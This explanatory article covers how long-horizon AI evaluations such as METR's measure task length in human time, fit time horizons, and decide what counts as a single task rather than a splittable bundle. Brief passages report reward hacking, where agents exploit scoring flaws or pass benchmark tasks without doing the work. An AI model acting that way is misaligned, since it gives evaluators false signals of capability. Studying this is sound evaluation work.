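# What counts as a task in long-horizon AI evaluation: independence, decomposability and parallel work

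## How evaluators measure the length of a task

Long-horizon AI evaluation tests AI systems on work that would take a person hours or days. Evaluators measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. They summarize a system's results as a time horizon, the task length at which they predict the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The best-known figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests models from the leading AI companies. Its researchers introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Others now also measure tasks in human time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of the company's own systems at 46% on research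 tasks that take a person two to four hours, and at 35% on those that take four to eight.

### From exam scores to hours

For years AI companies compared their models on standardised exams in subjects such as mathematics and law, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Such an exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, the scores no longer distinguish them, and somebody has to write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, this leaves no common scale for a long-term trend line. By January 2025 Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, thought it hard to build a durable benchmark at all, because models had caught up with people even on science questions that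 took experts hours.

Kwa and colleagues also complained that many benchmarks consist of artificial problems that nobody would pay to have solved, and that some test-writers keep only the problems that the best current models get wrong, which biases any comparison with people. A high score may also be a poor guide to how useful a model is outside the benchmark. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark while remaining useless for most tasks.

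Evaluators can put easy and hard tests on one scale by measuring how long each task takes a person. This works even for tasks that have no score in common, such as a three-second question and an eight-hour programming project. Kwa and colleagues could therefore plot GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of about two seconds, on the same chart as o3, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 110 minutes. They credit the idea to Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed describing AI systems by the length of time over which they outperform human experts.

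### Tasks, agents and baselines

A task in METR's tests has written instructions, a starting state (usually some code, data or documentation) and a program that scores the result. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that a newcomer can do them with the materials supplied. The agent attempting a task is a language model combined with software, often called a scaffold, that lets the model run commands, see the results and try again over many steps.

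A task suite is a collection of such tasks. The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six were single steps of up to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. One of these, which took people 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how one data format maps onto another and write a script to do the conversion. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.

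The spread matters because the method needs both tasks the agent can do and tasks it cannot, with the horizon somewhere between. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so its horizon could only be estimated loosely, at 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR had already enlarged the suite to 228 tasks by then. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a further update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

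A human baseline is a timed attempt at a task by a skilled person, whom METR calls a baseliner. Task lengths come from these baselines, so every later step in the calculation depends on them.

### From the stopwatch to the horizon

To measure a task's length, METR first has people attempt it. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent. On the HCAST tasks, METR records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for finishing, and for finishing faster than other participants. For their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, called baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

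Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. Many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some got bored or lacked the expertise, and the pay scheme gave people a reason to abandon a hard task for an easier one. Kwa and colleagues concede that dropping the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeeded. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%, though no variant of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

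RE-Bench instead gives each baseliner eight hours to score as high as possible. The task's length is therefore eight hours by definition, and the pass mark is the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on it.

When METR has no successful baseline for a task, as is the case for most long tasks, a researcher estimates its length instead. After METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human times for only five of them (METR, 2026).

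Next METR combines the successful times for each task into one number, using the geometric mean: multiply the *n* times together and take the *n*th root. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and four hours. The product is eight and its cube root is two, so METR records the task as two hours long. The ordinary average would be two hours and twenty minutes. Completion times tend to differ by ratios, with a few people taking several times as long as the rest, and the geometric mean gives those slow times less weight. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts models' success better. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. Individual times are also noisy. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

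METR then runs each agent on each task several times. It did about eight runs for the 2025 paper and now does six. Each run starts afresh and ends in a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold for passing. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. An agent that passes three out of six runs on a task has a success rate of 50% on that task.

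All these success rates, plotted against task length, form a cloud of points that drifts downwards as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to it, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's predicted chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and *β* are numbers that describe the agent. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a dozen variations on building a crossword do not dominate the result.

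On a logarithmic scale, going from ten minutes to twenty is as big a step as going from five hours to ten. Using this scale assumes that both doublings make a task harder for agents by the same amount. Fithian (2026) set out to relax that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Once METR has *h* and *β*, it can turn the formula round and find the task length for any success rate:

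$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For *p* = 0.8 the bracket is one quarter. An invented agent with *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1 therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of a quarter of that, or 30 minutes. The rest of its curve looks like this:

| Task length | Predicted success (invented agent) |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
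| 8 hours | 20% |

A second invented agent, with the same *h* but a slope of 0.5, would have an 80% horizon of seven and a half minutes. Two agents with the same *h* can therefore differ greatly in reliability. In the 2025 paper, the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

### Reading a two-hour horizon

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent can run on its own. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent could also run all night and fail at a task that takes a person ten minutes, and the long run would not increase its horizon.

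A 50% horizon describes average performance, so it is also a mistake to suppose that the agent can do every task up to that length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* invites this reading by describing the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, although the same page sets out the method given above. METR's data on GPT-5, which had a horizon at the time of about two hours and 17 minutes, show how much results can vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for around a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore sorts tasks by difficulty only roughly, and whether an agent will manage a given two-hour task depends heavily on which task it is. The horizon also doesn't show what work a manager could safely hand over, since, as METR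 points out, some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

### Total hours and the critical path

METR describes the horizon as the amount of *serial* human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Serial work is work whose steps have to come one after another, and the word matters, because an amount of human labour can have very different shapes. Here are two ways to arrange ten jobs of one hour each:

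```
Side by side                 In a row

start -> job 1  -> end       start -> job 1 -> job 2 -> job 3
start -> job 2  -> end             -> job 4 -> job 5 -> job 6
start -> job 3  -> end             -> job 7 -> job 8 -> job 9
  ... and so on ...                -> job 10 -> end
start -> job 10 -> end
```

Both sets of jobs take ten hours of labour. On the left, no job needs the result of any other, so ten people could finish them all in an hour. On the right, each job after the first depends on the result of the one before it, so only one person could work at a time and the jobs would still take ten hours. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent jobs, which takes one hour on the left and ten on the right. The work can't be finished faster than that, however many people do it.

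Most projects fall somewhere in between. Suppose a project starts with an hour of planning, continues with eight independent one-hour jobs, and ends with an hour of putting the pieces together. The total is still ten hours, and the critical path is three hours. Four workers would need four hours, because the eight middle jobs would take them two hours.

Human baseline times don't distinguish these cases, because a baseliner who works alone and does one thing at a time takes ten hours on any of them. The recorded time is the total hours of work, which equals the critical path only if no parts of the task could have been done in parallel. The suite's builders therefore have to decide what can count as one task before any timing starts.

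The decision can change the result enormously. The invented agent from the table, with its two-hour horizon, should solve about 670 of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, if they are typical of one-hour tasks. If we combine the same problems and enter them in the formula as a single thousand-hour task, the agent's predicted chance of success is 0.2%. METR would not count the combined problems as a thousand-hour task, even though one person would need a thousand hours to work through them.

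## The view that a task is a unit that cannot be trivially split

METR explains what counts as one task in the questions and answers on its results page, which went live in February 2026. Each task should be a "coherent, self-contained" unit of work that nobody could "trivially" split into "independent" pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't fit this description, and METR treats them as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

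METR's other example is a "needle in a haystack" search for a few facts in a text of ten million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 hours to read it all. But 670 people could finish in an hour, and a program could send each stretch of text to a separate copy of a model, so METR doesn't count the search as a long task either. Unlike a thousand separate problems, the search may have only one question and one answer, so having a single answer is evidently not enough to make something a single task.

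### What the words require

"Coherent" is the vaguest word in the definition, and METR doesn't explain it. It most naturally means that all the parts contribute to one result.

Whether a task is "self-contained" depends on what it needs from outside. A newcomer lacks context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts don't have.

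Two pieces of a task are independent if a worker can do either one without knowing how the other turned out. A rough practical test is to give each piece to a different stranger, with its share of the files, and see whether the results are correct and fit together.

The definition includes "trivially" because people can split almost any long piece of work somehow. A split is trivial when it is obvious and requires almost no extra work. METR doesn't say how much extra work makes a split nontrivial.

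In METR's note on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's two lead authors, describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour. This agrees with the definition for the thousand problems, since their critical path is one hour, but the two can disagree for mixed work. In the earlier ten-hour project, eight independent jobs come between planning and assembly. The project counts as one task because the eight jobs depend on the plan and the assembly depends on the eight jobs. It contains three hours of serial labour if "serial" refers to the critical path, but ten if it means one person doing everything in sequence, and METR's procedure would record ten. The definition therefore excludes bundles of entirely independent work from the suite, but it does not adjust for work within a task that could be done in parallel.

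### From a call for hard tasks to a written rule

METR had not yet written this rule down in 2023, when it offered to pay outsiders for hard tasks. The announcement, METR's *Bounty*, has a section headed "What is a task?", which says a task consists of a virtual machine for the agent to work in, a prompt, a file that sets up the machine and may score the result, and a way for the agent to submit its work. The definition includes nothing about splitting. METR even suggested that writers could make harder tasks by stringing smaller ones together, though it thought this "a bit sad" if the links were contrived, as when one task yields a password that decrypts the instructions for the next.

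The password example is an awkward case for the later definition. Nobody can start the second task without the password from the first, so the tasks are not independent, and if each takes an hour, the critical path is two hours. But a new worker who knew nothing about the first task except the password could do the second, so the pair demands no more memory or planning than either task alone. If METR wants to exclude such chains, it has to rely on the word "coherent".

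METR had a practical reason to care about padding because it paid writers by the length of the task. The base price was $3,000 for a task that would take ten hours for an engineer earning $100 an hour. A writer could in principle have doubled the fee by doubling the number of parts. METR warned that it would probably pay no bonus for a task very similar to ones it already had, but it set no rule against bundles.

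METR later moved its advice into a Task Development Guide. The guide's page on what makes a good task, *Desiderata*, keeps the tip about stringing tasks together and the reservation about passwords, but doesn't cover splitting or parallel work. On another page, *Specification*, METR tells writers to outline the steps of a task and estimate how long a person would need. That is most of the information needed to work out a critical path, but METR doesn't ask which steps depend on which.

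Kwa and colleagues come closer to this view in their 2025 paper, where they write that their suites "isolate a specific unit of work" that a person can reliably finish within a time limit. They don't say how to tell where one unit ends and another begins. They mention parallel work only in their list of 16 features that make a task messy, one of which is having to manage several real-time processes at once.

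METR did, however, split a task in a side experiment, which used five issues, or requests for a change, from one of its own code repositories. Issue 9 contained two separate pieces of work, so METR divided it. The first piece took one of the repository's maintainers 235 minutes and the second took five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the long piece on all five runs and got full marks for the short piece on all five. If METR had left the issue whole and required both parts, it would have recorded only a failure on a four-hour task and missed the model's success on the five-minute piece.

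When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it acknowledged that it had no rigid selection criteria and referred readers to these earlier documents for its principles. It again gave no rule on splitting. The definition on the results page is thus the first explicit one in the series. METR had already built the suite it applies to, so the definition probably describes what the task writers had been doing by judgement.

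### Why a thousand hours of problems are not a long task

A person working through the thousand problems in a row needs only an hour, some mathematics and the text of the problem for each one, including the last. An agent could therefore wipe its memory after every problem and lose nothing it needs. Wiping its memory while debugging a complex system, METR's example of a real multi-hour task, would be ruinous. A newcomer could do any of the thousand problems in an hour, though practice might make a person quicker and the bundle somewhat shorter than a thousand hours.

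A thousand agents that can each do at most an hour's work could therefore complete the bundle together, so completing it is no evidence that any agent can do a two-hour task.

A bundle's length is also arbitrary, because anyone who wants a two-thousand-hour task can add another thousand problems. An ordinary project can be lengthened in the same way, though this is harder to notice. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of coding a video game with a couple of levels and then adding many more. The essay treats the bigger game as harder because it takes more steps, each of which could go wrong. Under METR's definition, whether the bigger game is a longer task depends largely on whether the levels affect one another. If level 40 must bring back an enemy that the player learned to fight in level 12, the designer has to keep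 the whole game in mind, but if every level is a new maze built on the same code, levels 3 to 40 only repeat the same work.

In an interview, AXRP's *47* (2026), METR's David Rein said that one intuition behind task length is the number of actions a task requires, though he conceded that this was "mushy". A bare count would treat a bundle of a thousand problems as one long task, because the bundle takes about a thousand times as many actions as a single problem. To rule out the bundle, the actions must also build on each other. Rein hinted at this when he called one task more "expertise-heavy" than "serial action-heavy". That task involves breaking a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, a method of turning data into short fingerprints.

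The thousand problems fit well into METR's existing weighting of task families. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of a thousand one-hour problems would count as much as about 32 standalone one-hour tasks.

### Scoring the bundle

If we counted the thousand problems as one task anyway, we would need a rule for combining the thousand results into one. Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of solving each problem and its errors are independent, so failing one problem doesn't make it more likely to fail another.

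One option is to take the average score. The agent would solve 990 of the thousand problems on average, or 99%. It would also average 99% on ten problems or a million, so we could credit it with near-perfect work on tasks of any length.

Another is to demand that every answer be correct. The chance of that is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one in 23,000. The agent that looked almost perfect now looks hopeless.

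The last option is a pass mark. With about ten errors to be expected, the result depends almost entirely on where we put it:

| Correct answers needed, out of 1,000 | Chance that the agent passes |
|---|---|
| 980 | 99.9% |
| 990 | 58% |
| 995 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Every row describes the same agent doing the same work.

Demanding a perfect score may seem the natural choice, since METR's tasks also end in a pass or a fail and since the chance of success at least falls as the bundle grows. But what it measures is reliability on one-hour problems. If the agent solves each with probability *r*, its chance of solving *N* of them without an error is *r* to the power *N*, which reaches one half when

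$$N = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln r}.$$

For *r* = 0.9 that is about 7 problems, for 0.99 it is 69, and for 0.999 it is 693. The agent's apparent horizon would rise from 7 hours to 693 even if it never solved a problem that takes longer than an hour. Models that treat a long task as a chain of steps, each with a constant chance of failure, use the same arithmetic. But a mistake at step 12 of a chain can ruin step 13, whereas a mistake on one problem in a bundle doesn't affect the next and fails the whole bundle only because of the scoring rule.

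People would also do badly under this rule. METR sets task lengths from successful human baselines, and at a success rate of one in 23,000 it would never see one. An agent that gets every problem right will still fail if just ten of our thousand official answers are wrong. METR estimates that measuring horizons at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

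A task can be a single unit, rather than a bundle, even when its score adds up many small results. One of the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks is to build software that helps GPT-3.5, an old model, solve programming problems in Rust, and the score is the percentage of 175 problems solved. The problems are a bundle, but the person or agent doing the task spends the eight hours building one piece of software rather than solving them, and a change to that software can affect all 175 results.

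The choice of pass mark also matters for tasks that cannot be trivially split. When Kwa and colleagues used raw scores instead of passes and fails, the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly two hours, about double the usual estimate. They think this overstates what recent models can do, because averaging a score of 50% is easier than matching a person half the time. A factor of two is tolerable in a method with wide error bars, but for the bundle, the choice of rule changes the result from near-certain success to near-certain failure.

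### Cases near the line

Most real work falls somewhere between a set of separate problems and a single chain of reasoning. For example, a publisher could send the thirty chapters of a novel to thirty translators. If readers only need to follow the plot, this works, and the job is a bundle of separate tasks. In a literary translation, however, the hero's nickname has to be the same throughout, and a pun in chapter 2 may return in chapter 28, so somebody must read the whole book and write a glossary before the others start. Whether the job can be trivially split therefore depends on the quality the scorer demands.

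A similar disagreement arose in the comments on Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the essay that METR credits with the idea of the time horizon. One commenter argued that summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person a month but might soon be easy for AI, partly because the work can run in parallel. Ngo replied that an expert with a month would explore how the book's ideas connect, which is in effect a different task with the same instructions, and that AI would take considerably longer to match that.

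Porting a program means rewriting it in another programming language. The program's existing files may not be a good way to divide this work, even though the original programmers already decided what each file does and what it passes to the rest. The new language may handle errors or memory differently, and then a choice made in one file constrains all the others. An engineer would have to settle these conventions first, and then the files could be ported in parallel.

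Splitting a task can also duplicate the work of learning the code, as one of METR's own repository issues illustrates. Issue 11 required simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer took five minutes, an outside baseliner took 93, and no model completed it in about 30 runs. If we take the maintainer's five minutes as the writing time, the outsider spent nearly an hour and a half finding out how the code worked. Although the files look like ten small independent jobs, ten outsiders with one file each would all have to learn the code, spending nearly 15 hours of labour on it to finish less than five minutes sooner.

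How easily the work of proving a theorem can be split depends on how much of the proof has already been planned. Mathematicians often prove a hard result through lemmas, smaller results that together imply it. Once they have the right list of lemmas, several people can prove them separately. But finding the list may be most of the work, and a lemma that turns out to be false can force changes to the others. A task writer who lists the lemmas in the instructions, instead of stating only the theorem, therefore turns one long task into something close to a bundle of shorter ones, even though the finished proof may look the same either way.

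Finally, suppose a reviewer has to sort a thousand documents by a single consistent standard. If the standard is fixed in advance ("flag every contract without a termination clause"), the work can be divided as easily as the haystack search. If the reviewer has to develop the standard while reading, document 700 may show that the decision on document 12 was wrong. A team could still split most of the work by agreeing on a standard from the first fifty documents and dividing up the other 950, but the sorting would be somewhat less consistent.

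METR suggested work of this kind in its 2023 call for tasks, namely questions that require careful reading of many documents. It thought the harder versions would be a good test of agency, because the agent must decide which sources look promising and when to give up on one. That is compatible with its later view of the haystack, because a searcher makes such decisions when following a trail from file to file, but not when it has to read every page anyway.

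All of these jobs can be split in some way. They differ in how much work it takes to find the split, brief the workers and make the results fit together, and whether a split counts as trivial depends on how much of this work is acceptable. For the thousand problems, it takes a few minutes, compared with a thousand hours for the problems themselves. In the ten-hour project, planning and assembly take two hours, a fifth of the total. METR doesn't specify a threshold between these two proportions.

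### Who has to find the split

One objection is that how easily a task can be split is a matter of degree and depends on who is splitting it. A senior engineer may see at a glance how to divide a job that a junior engineer would do from start to finish. An AI company that can run a thousand copies of a model at little cost will accept clumsy splits that no human manager would. Ngo goes further, arguing that projects that take people much more than a year, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be broken into subtasks that don't require knowledge of the whole. If so, "long" may mean only that nobody has found the split yet. A task could even stop being long after METR had timed it, if somebody published a good way to divide it. METR had a similar concern in 2023, when it asked for tasks that would not become easy if someone released a library that solved them in a single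 call.

The best reply is to judge the split from the position of the person whose time METR measures, a skilled newcomer to the task. The task is a bundle if that person can see how to split it from the instructions alone. If they have to do part of the work to find the split, those hours belong to the task, and the baseline already includes them. By this test, a theorem given without its lemmas is a long task even if someone else could divide it, while the thousand problems are a bundle. The agent gets the same instructions as the person, so it has to find the split too. Some cases will remain borderline, but judging them is no more subjective than choosing the baseliner, and every task length already depends on that choice. A published decomposition would be a reason to retire the task or time it again.

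This keeps the definition usable for deciding which tasks belong in METR's suite, but it doesn't help measure how long those tasks are. Ngo suggested a notation that would help, which compares a system with *n* people working together for time *t*. In this notation, the thousand problems are an hour's work for a thousand people, and the ten-hour project is three hours' work for eight people.

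## What multi-hour tasks contain

METR's example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier attempts. METR doesn't work through a case, so the one below, including its times, is invented.

### A debugging session, round by round

An online shop charges some customers twice. An engineer who has never seen the shop's code gets a copy of it and a program that replays 10,000 old orders and reports every missing or repeated charge. The task is to fix the code so that the program reports none. The engineer spends 45 minutes reading the code and running the replay, which reports 212 double charges.

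Round 1 takes an hour. Each repeated charge comes five seconds after the original. The engineer guesses that the shop's program waits five seconds for the payment company to reply, then gives up and sends the charge again, even though the first one went through. The engineer labels every charge with its order number and has the payment company ignore any charge whose label it has already seen. This stops the double charges, but now 38 customers aren't charged for everything they bought.

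Round 2 takes 70 minutes. All 38 customers had paid for an order and then added an item to it. Their second charge was legitimate, but it had the same order number as the first, so the payment company ignored it. Somebody who didn't know about the new label would search the code for adding items, where nothing is wrong. The engineer adds a version number to the label and makes it go up whenever the shop saves the order. This restores the missing charges but also brings back 17 of the double charges.

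Round 3 takes 55 minutes. The 17 orders all used discount codes, and the program saves such orders again before it retries the charge. That raises the version number, so the payment company treats the retry as a new charge. Dropping the version number would fix this, but it would also restore the label from round 1 and lose the 38 charges again. So the engineer has the program create a label once, when the customer presses "pay", and store it in the order's record before sending the charge. Every charge is now correct, but the replay freezes halfway.

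Round 4 takes 50 minutes. The program locks the order's record while it stores the label and doesn't unlock it until the payment company replies. The stock-keeping program needs the same record, and the two programs wait for each other. Storing the label after the charge would end the freeze, but the engineer learned in round 3 that the label must exist before the first attempt. So the engineer changes the program to unlock the record as soon as the label is stored. The replay then shows no errors, and 20 minutes of final checks bring the total to five hours.

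A second engineer who joined after round 2 would save almost no time. The briefing would take both engineers 15 minutes, and the newcomer would then need 45 minutes to read the code, by which time round 3 would be nearly over. In round 4 they could test rival explanations of the freeze in parallel, which might cut that round from 50 minutes to 35, but that would only make up for the briefing. The job would still take five hours and would use about seven hours of labour.

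Two engineers couldn't have divided the work at the start either, because nobody could have listed the subtasks. The subtask in round 3 was to stop the label from changing between a charge and its retry, and it existed only because the engineer had chosen to use a label in round 1. An engineer who had instead lengthened the wait from five seconds to thirty would have run into different faults. The only plan available in advance was to find the cause, fix it, run the replay and repeat, which would have given a second engineer nothing to start on.

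The finished repair might be twenty lines of code, which would take a few minutes to type. Real work can also take much longer than typing the result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's study of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for every 1% gain in speed. METR calls the figure very uncertain, but the contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

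Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 baselines, which are human attempts at METR's own tasks. The baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up port forwarding, a way of routing network traffic. On tasks of five to fifteen minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore contain as little as two and a half minutes of actual work.

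### Tasks from one minute to eight hours

The tasks below come from Kwa and colleagues, except for the second, which Rein described in the AXRP interview.

| Task and human time | Given | To produce | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a fact (1 minute) | A simple question, with Wikipedia to search | An answer | Whether the answer is right |
| Process a small data file (a few minutes for an expert, 15 to 30 for a junior) | A table of 50 or 100 rows | A script of 20 or 30 lines | Whether the script handles the data correctly |
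| Convert data (56 minutes) | Example files in the old and new formats, without the rules that connect them | A script that does the conversion | Whether the converted data are right |
| Repair a language model (8 hours) | A model with its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, in scrambled order | A working model | How well the model predicts a test set of web text |
| Speed up a trading simulator (8 hours) | A program that tests trades on past data | A version with custom code for graphics chips | Speed, with a target of 30 times faster, and unchanged behaviour |

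In the two shortest tasks, each step depends on the one before it, but a worker can list all the steps before starting. To process the data file, for example, a worker looks at the columns, writes the script, runs it and corrects any errors.

The conversion task takes a little iteration, because a rule that fits the first example may fail on the third and need revising. Even so, two people could probably work out the rules for different parts of the data separately. According to Kwa and colleagues, only tasks at least about this long could be worthwhile projects in their own right.

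In the eight-hour tasks, the worker has to choose each next step based on earlier results. Someone repairing the language model has to find out how the embeddings were scrambled before choosing a repair, and measure the repaired model before deciding whether more training would help. Someone speeding up the simulator has to start by finding the slowest part. Once that part runs quickly, another part is the slowest, and the worker may have had no reason to look at it earlier.

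Some long tasks are structured differently. In Rein's hashing task, the worker gets a modified version of the MD5 algorithm and must find two different inputs that produce the same fingerprint. A program can easily score the answer by computing both fingerprints and comparing them. The worker needs to know which published attacks on MD5 might apply, understand the algorithm well enough to see what the modification changes, and adapt the attack. These steps must be done in order, and most of the difficulty is in the knowledge they require. Rein thought that METR had never timed a person on this task and had only estimated its length.

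### Installing Windows XP

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes one long task in unusual detail. Bercovich wrote the task for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that an agent does by typing commands. The agent gets a copy of the Windows XP installation disc, a tool that reads the licence key, and a few short paragraphs of instructions. It has to leave a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running at the Windows login screen, with a web page where somebody can watch it.

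The difficulty is that Windows XP expects a person to click through its installer. The agent has to do the following in order:

1. Unpack the disc and add a file that answers every question the installer might ask, which takes dozens of settings.
2. Add scripts that create the user account.
3. Rebuild the disc so that the virtual machine can start from it.
4. Run the installation, which takes 30 to 60 minutes, and check every few minutes whether the virtual hard disk has stopped growing.
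5. Shut the machine down and restart it without the disc.

If step 1 leaves out a setting, the installer opens a window in step 4 and waits indefinitely for a click. The agent then has to fix the file, rebuild the disc and restart the installation. The whole task has a two-hour limit, so the agent has time for very few such attempts.

The scoring program looks for the digital fingerprints of 12 Windows files on the virtual disk. It also compares a screenshot with reference pictures of the login screen and requires a match of at least 85%. Finally, it searches for the new user's account picture, which is on the disk only if the setup scripts ran. These checks are necessary because a half-finished installation also leaves many Windows files on the disk.

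The agent has a time limit of two hours, and Bercovich doesn't give a human completion time. Elapsed time would be a poor measure of the work in this task anyway, because up to an hour of each attempt is spent waiting. The wait is on the critical path but involves almost no labour. Bercovich is wary of such tasks, and prefers 30 minutes of an agent wrestling with a problem to 30 minutes of a computer compiling code.

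Bercovich also argues that real difficulty is conceptual, and that adding more of the same material to a task doesn't improve it. METR, by contrast, tells its task writers that it would like much of the difficulty to come from mundane obstacles, such as messy data, unhelpful search results and keeping track of information, rather than from one tricky puzzle. Both rule out padding, but they disagree about jobs like the Windows installation, where no single step requires a brilliant idea and a small early oversight can waste an hour. METR's advice is better suited to measuring length, because a puzzle with one clever solution may take an expert ten minutes or ten days.

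### The long end of the suite

METR built Time Horizon 1.1, its enlarged suite of 228 tasks, by adding 73 tasks to the original 170 and removing 15. It also revised 53 others, changing the human time for 26 of them. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with a measured human time fell from six to five. METR relies on estimates for the other 26 long tasks.

Some of the estimates come from experts' judgement, and others from quality-assurance runs, in which someone works through a task to check that it functions, without the strict conditions of a baseline. Kwa and colleagues also compared untimed tasks with similar ones that people had finished. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses the public part of HCAST, describes an untimed task's figure as a forecast by the task's creator. METR publishes no margin of error for these figures, so *Think Fast* assumes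 the true length is between 0.7 and 1.5 times the stated one.

That range looks optimistic. Kwa and colleagues compared estimates with real times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source software that includes engineers' estimates of how long each repair would take. METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes. On two repairs estimated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, as predicted. The estimates assumed an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, so the comparison is a little unfair. Six tasks are also very few, and none had an estimate above four hours. Nobody knows how accurate such estimates are for tasks of eight hours or more, where METR depends on them most.

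Errors in individual estimates of task length partly cancel out, but a shared error does not. If METR's figures for long tasks were all twice the true length, an agent with a measured horizon of 16 hours would have a true horizon of about eight. The published confidence intervals don't account for a shared error. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs while keeping each task's recorded length fixed, so the intervals show how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite.

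Adding long tasks narrowed the intervals. METR reports that for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. The improvement didn't last, because the models kept getting better. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, already describes the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models can do almost everything in it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

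Because the best models fail so few of the tasks, small decisions in the analysis also have a larger effect on their estimated horizons. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. METR's November 2026 update adds far longer tasks.

### Why long tasks are scarce

A long task for such a suite has to meet several conditions, each of which rules out otherwise suitable work. METR's advice to task writers lists tempting ideas with better replacements. Making a video game is long and hard to divide, but somebody would have to play the game to score it, so METR suggests a payment system that must pass automatic tests. A Python interpreter, a program that runs Python code, is easy to test, but models' training data probably includes existing ones, so METR suggests inventing a new language. A long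 forensic investigation shouldn't end in a yes-or-no answer, because an agent could guess it.

Task writers also have to stop agents from cheating. Bercovich cites an audit of five public benchmarks for command-line agents, which found that agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks without doing the work. Even a sound task may be impractical. The Windows installation task never entered the official first version of Terminal-Bench because it took too long to run.

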